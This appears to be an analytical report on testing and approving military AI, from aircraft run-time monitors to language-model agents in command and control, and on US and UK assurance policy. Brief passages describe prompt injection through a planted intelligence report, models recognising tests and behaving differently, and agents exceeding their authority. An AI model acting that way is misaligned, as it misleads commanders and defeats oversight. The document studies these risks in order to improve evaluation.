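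Learned controllers have flown the X-62A too. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as an F-16 that an AI agent can fly in live air-to-air engagements, and links its recent flights to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. One team trained a new type of network for live autonomous flight within six months. But according to the paper, the aircraft does not integrate real-world sensors, uncooperative opponents or missions beyond air combat, so these flights are weak evidence of how a learned controller would perform against a real enemy.

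The Guardrails flights had a human pilot, so they did not test the system with a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a similar monitor in a detailed simulation of the X-62A flown by a neural network. Once tuned, the monitor prevented the network from breaking the limits.

Plans for real flights with such a combination have been cautious. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed test on the X-62A or a Learjet. The plan called for fixed altitude limits, no adversary and scenarios prepared in advance. It also included separate tests of the monitor, with a scripted controller in place of the network.

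### Why recognition errors are harder to catch

An altimeter measures how close an aircraft is to its altitude floor, but no instrument measures how close the vehicle model is to a wrong label. A simple, verified program that could recognise every mistake the model makes would have to identify vehicles better than the model does, in which case an armed force could use that program instead.

Another difference is that an aircraft takes seconds to reach a limit, so a monitor can track it as it gets close and intervene, whereas a classifier can produce a wrong label from a single image without warning.

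The guidebook suggests a decision module could check whether an input lies outside the range of the training data, or whether a very small change to the input would alter the output. Both checks could help, but detectors of unfamiliar inputs miss many of the cases that matter, and a wrong output can stay the same when the input changes slightly. Simple physical checks are more dependable, though they catch fewer errors. If the model labels a vehicle as a type of launcher that cannot exceed 60 kilometres an hour, and the vehicle is moving at 100, software can reject the label.

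The backup is also less certain. A level turn is known to be safe in open airspace, but an analyst who receives a doubtful image may have no better information than the model. Withholding an answer is itself risky if the vehicle is a launcher about to fire.

Run-time limits can still reduce the harm from a wrong label. A verified boundary could keep an armed aircraft away from a town however the model labels vehicles. But it would not protect the driver of a truck inside the permitted area that the model had labelled a rocket launcher.

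## General-purpose models and agents in command and control

The vehicle model can give only ten answers, and testers can mark each one right or wrong. Armed forces are now also buying language models, which can answer almost any question, and agents, which use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Many of these systems are for command and control, the work of directing forces towards a mission. Richard and colleagues note that in June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

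Suppose an agent has the vehicle model as one of its tools, and an officer asks the agent where an enemy armoured battalion is heading. The agent chooses which radar images to request, sends them to the vehicle model, searches intelligence reports and saves its conclusions in a memory available in later sessions. It then recommends where to move a unit. Testing the vehicle model covers only one of these steps.

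### From a label to a course of action

All four scientific problems get harder with a general-purpose agent. Its operating envelope has to describe questions, documents and tools as well as terrain and radar angles. Its recommendation comes without a list of scores, and no prediction set could list every possible plan. An explanation has to account for a sequence of actions, which is why DARPA made the interpretability of agents a separate research challenge. Compression can also do more damage, because one changed answer early in a task may change the agent's later actions.

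Marking the results is also difficult because two good staff officers may write different plans, so testers have no single correct answer to compare a plan with. A plan may also look sound even though the agent relied on an invented report or used a tool without authority. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring every step an agent took (its trajectory), not only the final result. It adds that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

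Testers can ask another language model to judge each trajectory. Richard and colleagues report that no judge did well on every type of task in the first set of agent trajectories that experts had marked for checking such judges. Rewording the marking instructions without altering their meaning could change the verdicts. Changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised the rate of false positives by up to 90%. The reviewers consider these judges more suitable for exploration than for certification. Tests that people write can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a standard customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

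Agents also give opponents a new way to attack. A language model may treat text in a document as an instruction, so an opponent could plant a report that tells the agent to ignore certain sightings. Software that checks the report's format would not detect the planted instruction.

### How errors compound

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting 20 steps right is:

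0.99²⁰ = 0.818, or about 82%

Over 100 steps the chance falls to 37%. For a 90% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, the agent would need to be right about 99.5% of the time at each step.

In real tasks, errors at different steps are rarely independent. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each goes wrong in 1% of runs. If no run has more than one error, 80% of runs are error-free. If all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% are error-free. The same reliability per step can therefore produce any success rate from 80% to 99%, so testers have to run whole tasks to find the actual rate.

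Steps can be dependent because one error can lead to others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models become more likely to make mistakes when the record of the task contains their own earlier mistakes. This matters most for tasks that can still succeed after one mistake. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, a 20-step task has a 98% chance of at most one error. If the first error raises the chance of error to 10% on every later step, the chance of at most one error falls to 90%.

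Showing the model only its most recent steps reduced the problem, but an agent tracking a battalion needs the earlier steps too. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. That experiment used simple tasks, such as keeping a running sum, so the result may not hold for military planning.

Agents can also recover from mistakes, and some tasks are harder than others. The philosopher Toby Ord at first proposed a simpler model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need for it. An agent that completes half of all 60-minute tasks would then complete 80% of 19-minute tasks. But the evaluation group METR had found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete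 Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the tasks agents completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time, which would make them 10 to 15 minutes long in this example, rather than 19.

Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks have a 0.1% risk of failure at every step and the other half have a 5% risk. The average risk at the first step is 2.6%. By step 21 most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average risk among the surviving runs is 1.4%, although the risk within each task has not changed. A falling average failure rate therefore gives a commander little reason to expect the risk to fall during a hard task.

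### Repeating the same question

An accuracy score from one attempt per question does not show whether a model would succeed again. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) asked each of 18 language models the same 544 questions six times. The questions, in 136 families of four similar ones, are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

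The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers calculated that, with four tries at each of the four questions in a family, the same models would get all 16 answers right 86% of the time on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% across the five.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, hardly varied between tries. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and it answered 97.5% of questions correctly four times in a row.

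Testers can find a fixed failure in one try, but only if they ask the question that triggers it. Among the 12 best models, in most question families with any errors, the model made errors on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who used one version to represent all four would usually have missed the fault. Asking a second model to check the first may not help, because both may fail on the same version, as 15 of the 18 models did in one family.

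The 86% figure does not estimate reliability in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that had made earlier models fail. The test also involved no tools or long tasks. People given one attempt at the original question in each family answered 91% correctly, but nobody measured their consistency. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, which would be a serious weakness in an agent that reads maps or radar pictures.

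Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency in agents by running 15 models five times on each task. The tasks included web research and customer service. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the consistency score for a task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability, and consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse with reworded instructions.

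The newest models in that experiment date from mid-2026, and consistency may have improved since. In Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra was consistently right on 83% of families, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was consistently right on 92%.

### Advice in simulated crises

Military researchers have looked for the same variation in language models' advice. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise an American president in a fictional crisis over the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 answers at a time and scored how much each pair differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. All five models gave answers that differed in meaning as well as wording. For most models, rewording the prompt could change the advice more than their built-in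 randomness did.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a multiple-choice format that makes disagreement easier to count. Eight models advised states in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the options ranged from no escalation through conventional force to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the countries, sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes, and asked every resulting question five times.

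Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in some runs but not others. Only 11% of questions produced both a nuclear option and no escalation, so the swings were usually smaller than the 24% figure suggests. The order of the options changed between runs, which may explain some of the variation, but the models showed little overall preference for any position in the list.

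A single run is too few, and five may be as well. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, testers who run it five times have a 33% chance of never seeing that recommendation. They would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

However, consistency does not prove that a model's advice is good. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human answers to compare the models' answers with, and experts might also disagree with one another on such questions.

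A model's behaviour can also change greatly with the situation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight with a deadline. The samples are small, and the scenarios differed in more than their deadlines. Even so, a ranking based only on the open-ended games would have been wrong for the games with deadlines.

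### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and asked what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, which they placed in four groups:

| Group | What existing tests assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents devise new sequences of actions, and two that look alike may have very different consequences |
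| Specifiability | Testers know which inputs the system will receive | Agents choose their sources while they work |
| Specifiability | The system connects to a fixed set of tools and other systems | New tools and agents can join after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step depends on earlier ones, and memory can link one trial to the next |
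| Stability | Results remain valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour while the software stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder their priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | Tests of the parts help to predict the whole | Agents exchange free text that nobody can specify in advance |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | Agents act quickly, change over time and delegate to other agents |

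To illustrate the first assumption, the reviewers describe an agent that proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit moving between support areas. The other screens the main force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before it attacks. A tester who put both moves in one class might check only the harmless one. Kelly and colleagues found that models often fail just one of four similar questions, which suggests this is a real danger.

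In one of the review's five command scenarios, an agent maintains a group of warships' shared picture of nearby vessels and aircraft. It uses radar, sonar and allied reports, and decides which ship or aircraft to query when it finds a gap. If jamming leads the agent to consult different sources, testers cannot easily tell how much of any change in the picture's accuracy came from the jamming itself and how much from the choice of sources.

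The agent also carries the picture and its own inferences over from one watch to the next. If it has inferred that a distant contact is a fishing boat, the relieving officer may mistake the inference for a sighting. Current practice does not call for a new test because the software has not changed, but the agent's memory now differs from the one testers examined. Erasing the memory would restore the tested condition but also remove the continuity between watches that the agent is meant to provide.

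### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim that an agent will behave acceptably in command and control. They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods mature. Four types stand out:

- The agent is suitable for a stated role in stated conditions, such as advising on unit moves in one theatre.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid trajectory even when the final answer looks acceptable.
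- Software checks the most consequential actions against written rules before they take effect.
- The agent's behaviour varies between runs by no more than a stated amount.

The third claim is the most practical. Like a run-time monitor on an aircraft, software can block any order to move a unit if an officer has not approved the order, whatever reasoning led to it. The first claim is based on a practice of self-driving car makers, who list the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may operate, but nobody can list an opponent's actions in the same way.

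The fourth claim requires many runs to test. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks in testing, and its owners want to detect a fall to 85% in service. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a standard statistical test, they would need about 680 independent runs before the change and 680 after it. One suggestion in the review is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested, give it samples of the same inputs as the agent in service, and compare their behaviour. This would reveal a growing difference between the two but not which is right.

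The remaining claims are about tracing and correcting faults, and about predicting how groups of agents behave. Groups need their own tests. The review cites one experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two language models, but less than 3% of the time by attacking either model alone.

### Weaknesses in the argument

The review identifies the assumption that people can supervise these systems, but does not assess how to restore their ability to do so. This is its largest omission, because governments rely heavily on human oversight to make such systems acceptable. The review does explain why oversight is hard to measure. If officers approve nearly every recommendation, the agent may be very reliable, or the officers may have stopped checking.

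The reviewers inferred how agents affect each assumption from descriptions of agents and test methods, without running experiments. The studies of run-to-run variation support their conclusion about repeatability, but none tested a command system that keeps its memory for weeks. Classified programmes may have better methods than the public documents describe.

The review does not measure how far each assumption fails, and a weakened assumption may still be good enough. Some of the difficulty comes from design choices. A single agent with a fixed list of tools and a memory that resets after each task would come much closer to meeting several of the assumptions. It would be less useful, but a buyer could reasonably accept that in exchange for stronger evidence.

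Human headquarters break many of the same assumptions. Staff officers choose their own sources, misremember things and write different plans from the same information, and armed forces manage this with training, exercises and supervision. A fairer test would therefore compare a staff that uses the agent with one that does not, in the same exercises. Human staffs do have the advantage that their mistakes are probably more varied. If every headquarters uses the same model, they may all make the same mistake at the same time.

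### Tests that forecast behaviour in use

DARPA's AI Forge programme includes a research challenge, "Predictive Evaluation for Mission Assurance", to develop tests whose results credibly predict how an agent will perform on a mission. Today's fixed sets of questions do not do this. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, which makes their test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

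The challenge calls for testers to intervene while the agent works. In a simulated mission, they might cut off a sensor or introduce a false report, then see whether the agent notices and adapts. The programme also calls for attempts to provoke deception or drift from the assigned goal, and for estimates of rare, catastrophic failures as well as average performance.

Testers could judge such a method by recording its forecasts before an exercise and comparing them with what happens. They might record, for example, that the agent will complete 85% of its tasks and exceed its authority in fewer than 1% of them. Over many exercises, this would show whether the forecasts can be trusted. DARPA's description of the challenge does not say how accurate the forecasts should be.

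Forecasts of rare failures would be much harder to check. To show that an agent exceeds its authority in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions, testers would need 2,995 independent missions without a violation, the same number as for the truck images. At an hour each, the missions would take about 125 days to simulate. Running many simulations at once would shorten this, but expert review at 30 minutes per trajectory would still take about 1,500 hours. Live exercises are more realistic, but no armed force could hold thousands of them for each new version of an agent.

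## How defence organisations decide with incomplete evidence

Armed forces must accept or reject AI-enabled systems before anyone can reliably predict how the systems will behave in new conditions. Official policy determines who decides, what evidence they must see, and what they do if the system later fails. American policy since January 2026 has prioritised speed and left officials to write many of the testing methods afterwards. British policy sets out more of the tests, but leaves named individuals to judge how much evidence is enough.

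### American policy and the 30-day target

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook advises government test teams to move from separate test phases to a continuous "campaign of learning", in which testers join a project before it becomes a formal programme and keep gathering evidence after fielding. The National Academies committee's 2023 advice to the US Air Force also moves away from separate phases. The guidebook's first release leaves most of the problems of testing generative AI to later releases.

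The emphasis changed in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued a new AI strategy. Under the strategy, the department's chief digital and AI office must arrange for suppliers' newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and this is a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to fielding, and calls for a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", in remarks reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

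The board might be able to waive many of the detailed testing rules, because they are departmental policy. For example, the Pentagon's 2024 manual calls for a test set that developers never see, and the board could presumably waive that.

The strategy still calls for testing, through continuous experiments in the field with feedback from operators within days. The department will judge its AI projects by how much people use them and how they affect missions, and will base future funding mainly on those measures. Usage is a poor measure of accuracy, since analysts might like the vehicle model and use it constantly even if many of its labels were wrong.

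In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made assurance one of four pillars of American policy on AI in national security, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must ensure that their AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons. It gave named officials 120 days, until early October, to write a joint assurance strategy and submit standard test methods for review. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

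The Biden administration sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The new policy moves testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of contracts. Small Wars Journal notes that the policy keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability but drops the requirement for several layers of review before deployment.

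The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "without failure, under given conditions", and its definition of robustness includes maintaining a level of performance outside the intended operating conditions. If these definitions are read literally, the vehicle model would probably fail both, because it mislabels 6% of its test images and similar networks have lost most of their accuracy on new ground. Testers also cannot show that a model performs well in every condition outside the intended ones, because nobody can list them all. The standard test methods will have to translate these definitions into measurable requirements, such as a minimum accuracy in several named conditions outside the operating envelope.

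### British policy and the people who own the risk

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers British defence projects that include AI, apart from low-risk uses such as ordinary office software. It specifically includes software that recognises objects in surveillance images, so it would cover the vehicle model. The directive separates what project teams "must" do from what they "should" do. Its cover note describes the requirements as an aiming point, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the resulting risk and plan how it will comply.

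Under JSP 936, risk owners, who answer for a system's risks, must judge throughout its life whether the evidence of its dependability is adequate. The document offers no scale for measuring dependability. The more that users rely on the system, the more confidence the risk owner needs. Each main branch of the ministry also appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its projects have proper assurance. When a system moves from developers to users, the receiving branch's officer must understand and accept the risk.

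The level of approval depends on a rating of the system's ethical risk, which combines how likely harm is with how serious it would be:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent under-secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body with oversight of the whole ministry, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The branch that runs the project |

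The rating uses residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended, so it can be too low if a safeguard works less well than expected. Suppose the risk of the vehicle model mistaking trucks for rocket launchers would be severe without safeguards, but the team rates it as moderate because it expects an analyst to catch nine in ten of these errors. If the analyst trusts the model too much and catches only one in ten, nine times as many errors will get through as the team assumed, and a branch will have approved a risk that should have gone to the top of the ministry. Teams should therefore measure what share of errors analysts catch before they use that figure in a rating.

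### How the two policies treat the scientific problems

The American entries below combine the January strategy, the June memorandum and the guidebook, which is only advisory.

| Point | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence | Commanders and agency heads are accountable, and a board can waive requirements that are not in law | Risk owners judge it, and the most serious risks go to senior officials or ministers |
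| New conditions | Systems must be robust, including outside their intended conditions | Teams must test across the operating envelope, including its edges, and show safe behaviour outside it |
| Uncertainty | The memorandum sets no requirement; the guidebook advises testing whether users' trust matches reliability | Models should provide measures of uncertainty that users understand |
| Explanation | The memorandum sets no requirement; the guidebook advises checking that a model decides for the right reasons | Each group of users needs enough understanding for its role |
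| Changed models | Suppliers must not be able to make material changes without the government's knowledge and approval | Teams must test both old and new behaviour after an update |
| After fielding | Agencies must be able to monitor systems and correct them | Teams must monitor conditions and performance, and withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably |

British policy requires less of AI in new conditions, so it is easier to satisfy honestly. The Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its operating envelope, or guarantee that it will be error-free inside it. It requires only that a system respond safely to inputs outside the envelope. The vehicle model could do this by passing the image to an analyst, provided that something detects that the image is unusual. Software can easily check the radar angle or the aircraft's position, but it might fail to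 detect an eleventh vehicle type. Teams must also limit where, when or for what purpose a system operates, or otherwise contain its behaviour.

Both governments leave the hardest choices about uncertainty to individual programmes. The British requirement is only a recommendation ("should"), and JSP 936 sets no maximum calibration error. A team could meet the requirement by displaying the vehicle model's confidence score, even if that score became misleading in woodland.

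JSP 936 says that explaining an individual decision in terms people understand may be impossible, and that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems". Relying on performance fits the evidence that explanation methods can be unreliable, but it means that testers have to find any shortcuts a model has learned. The ministry partly addresses this by telling teams to collect the final test data separately from the training data where possible.

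The British rules on changed models, set out in JSP 936, cover more than retraining. Teams must show that a model still performs satisfactorily after a substantial change to the system that runs it, such as a new processor or operating system. They must also analyse any differences between the test system and the one in service. JSP 936 does not mention compression, but these rules ought to cover it, because a compressed copy on an aircraft's computer would differ from the tested system in software and hardware.

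A company that runs a language model on its own servers could replace it overnight, leaving the armed force with test results for a model it no longer uses. The American rule on supplier changes, set out in the June memorandum, requires agencies to prevent this through contracts or other means. But the January strategy also calls for new models within 30 days and system designs that let users swap parts at commercial speed. Officials will have to approve frequent changes, and their approval will give little assurance unless they have time to retest.

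Both governments leave a lot to judgement. Phrases such as "appropriate rate" and "commensurate with the risk" let JSP 936 cover everything from personnel software to weapons, but two risk owners could reach opposite decisions from the same 94% score. The ministry suggests one useful comparison, between an AI system's overall performance and that of whatever it replaces, to show that the new system is at least as good. This can still mislead, because the vehicle model would count as an improvement if it beat analysts by three percentage points on average but recognised fewer rocket launchers than they did.

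### Working with allies

British forces may also use models that other countries have developed and approved. Under JSP 936, the Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that a foreign model meets British policy and must have a statement of ethical assurance for it. If an American model changed every few months, the officer would have to repeat this check for each version or rely on American tests.

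A shared standard would help. When the ministry wrote JSP 936 in 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The ministry described the details of working with partners as "a live discussion". The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in 2025, but it can only advise EU governments on what to field. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not provide a shared standard for them.

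### What American auditors found

Written policy has little effect without people to carry it out. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a 2022 plan that divided the Pentagon's programme for the responsible use of AI into 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and appointing people to lead the work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 were still incomplete in April 2026. The responsible-AI team had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February.

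The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that gap, officials from four parts of the department had problems they thought collaboration would have helped to solve, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council has since resumed meeting but has no charter, so GAO warned that it could stop again. The department agreed to write a charter and address the staffing problem, although officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

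GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified operational risks. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Bot Mutiny adds that the Marine Corps could not use the department's responsible-AI tools on classified networks, and that the Air Force found suppliers' models not transparent enough.

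These findings concern oversight, not how well the systems work. The ten projects come from at least 378 across the department, and GAO cautions against generalising from them. The offices answered in the summer of 2025, before the January strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused the gaps. Even so, it is a serious concern that four offices had not identified risks, because they cannot knowingly accept risks they are unaware of.

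### The case for fielding early

Some defence leaders argue that slow testing is itself a military risk. In its January strategy, the Department of War states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It argues that military AI is a race, that commercial models improve quickly, and that a force with old models will fall behind. It also expects to learn more from operators' feedback than from lengthy central planning. Research on distribution shift partly supports this expectation, because test data seldom match the conditions of an operation and real use produces data that do.

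*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used the language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in its 2026 campaign against Iran. The command generated and prioritised about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures are evidence of speed, but do not show how many of the targets were correct or how many a slower process would have rejected.

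Fielding a system early and improving it in use works only if people notice its faults quickly. Suppose analysts working alone label 85% of images correctly. In a new theatre, the vehicle model has an 80% chance of keeping its 94% accuracy and a 20% chance of falling to 50%. A month of local testing would show which, and the commander would then use the model only if it worked. The expected accuracy over a year would be:

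| Decision | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test for a month, then decide | 91.6% |
| Field at once, and notice any fault after one month | 91.6% |
| Field at once, and notice any fault after six months | 88.7% |
| Field at once, and never notice a fault | 85.2% |

In this example, fielding at once does as well as testing first only if users would discover a fault within a month. This is plausible for software that drafts routine reports, since its users can read and correct the drafts. It is much less likely for target recognition, because users may learn a vehicle's actual type late or never. The averages also give every error the same weight, even though correcting the software afterwards cannot undo an attack on the wrong vehicle.

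Defence organisations do not always have to choose between speed and assurance. The Pentagon's 2022 plan presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because people are quicker to use systems they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI.

### Whether testers can keep up

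Kane and Chaudhry agree with the advocates of speed that the Pentagon needed to remove many of its barriers, but they object that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it fields. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testing facilities or staff. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it also missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has said nothing publicly about their status. Without results from those projects, outsiders cannot judge whether improving systems rapidly in the field is working.

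They also cite a 2025 test in which leading language models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Current models may do better, but the wide range is a good reason to test a model on the task it will perform. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators will stop using a model if nobody has identified where it fails.

Some of their criticism of the June memorandum goes too far. They link the memorandum to the one-month deployment target, which comes from the January strategy. They also object that it names no office responsible for assurance, although it assigns named officials to write the assurance strategy and test methods. However, the memorandum does not fund the work or establish an independent authority to approve individual systems.

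Showing that an agent exceeds its authority in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions takes 1,500 hours of expert review. By a rough calculation, thirteen reviewers each working 120 hours a month could finish this within the 30-day target, so the target does not by itself rule out serious testing. But if eight suppliers each released four models a year, reviewing them all for this one type of failure in one role would take about 48,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of some 33 experts.

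### Whether some systems can be assured at all

Others question whether some military AI systems can be assured at all, however many testers there are. They include the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry. The evidence on new scenes, unfamiliar inputs and hidden faults supports their doubts, especially for general-purpose agents.

The Ministry of Defence accepts part of this argument. It lists imprecise requirements, excessive complexity and unpredictable behaviour among the reasons why AI may be harder to assure than ordinary software. It says that in some applications these problems will "simply present too much risk" and that teams must not adopt AI there, but it does not list those applications. The ministry also considers it much more likely that a team could eventually find a safe way to deliver a given idea than that no safe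 way exists.

Whether a system can be assured depends on what is claimed about it. Nobody can show that the vehicle model will recognise every vehicle everywhere, but testers can show that it is right at least nine times in ten on images like those they collected over one area. Sceptics can reply that such a claim may be too narrow to be useful in war, since an opponent will try to fight outside the tested conditions. They can also object that a general-purpose agent restricted to a few well-tested tasks is no longer what commanders wanted.

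People make mistakes too, and JSP 936 allows teams to argue that an AI system carries no more risk than the human decisions it replaces. That argument is fair only if someone has measured how well people perform the same task under the same conditions. Some military experiments have not measured this, including the tests of language models' advice in nuclear crises.

### Narrow claims with expiry dates

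Between these positions is a proposal to approve systems for narrow uses and limited periods, with a named person responsible for the risk. The ten narrower claims that Richard and colleagues propose for agents follow the same approach. For the vehicle model, an approval might include these terms:

- It covers version 4 of the model, in its 8-bit form, on one type of aircraft computer.
- The model identifies ten named vehicle types over open grassland, at radar angles of 15 to 30 degrees, and is right at least 90% of the time.
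- An analyst checks every image that the model labels as a rocket launcher.
- A named officer accepts the remaining risk and can suspend the system.
- The approval ends after six months, or earlier if any of the other terms no longer holds.

Testers could base the time limit on how quickly performance has declined in the past. Allowing for the margin of error, a cautious estimate of the vehicle model's accuracy is 93.15%. If similar models have lost half a point a month in service, that estimate would fall to the required 90% after about six months. But performance can also drop suddenly, for example if an opponent changes camouflage. The model would still need monitoring, because the time limit only restricts how long an undetected fault can last.

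The best evidence for tying approval to a particular version of a model is that retrained or compressed models can behave very differently from the original despite similar test scores. The case for tying it to a calendar date is weaker and rests mainly on the likelihood that operating conditions will change.

British policy rules on operating envelopes, risk owners and retesting already contain much of this approach. The ministry's main branches also report on their ethical assurance every year. However, JSP 936 does not set a general expiry date for the approval of individual systems.

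American policy already uses expiry dates for exceptions to a contracting rule. Under the June memorandum, agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency can make an exception for no more than a year, and its head must personally report the exception to the president's advisers within 30 days. The January strategy has no comparable time limit for waivers from the Barrier Removal Board. Applying the same rule to waived tests would let a commander field a system quickly in an emergency, while making someone responsible for completing the tests later.

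Narrow approvals also have drawbacks. If fighting moves from grassland into woodland, a commander might lose the use of the vehicle model just when analysts are busiest. An approval could expire during an operation, when nobody has time for new tests. Officers might then renew it as a formality, so the expiry date would no longer protect anyone. One safeguard would be to allow one short extension and require new evidence for any further extension.

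Naming a risk owner helps only if that person can refuse to accept the risk. An officer whose superiors measure success by speed of deployment may feel unable to refuse, and one without access to the supplier's data may be unable to judge the evidence. JSP 936 therefore advises teams to consider access to data and algorithms when they negotiate contracts. If the buyer waits until after signing, the supplier may have no obligation to provide either.
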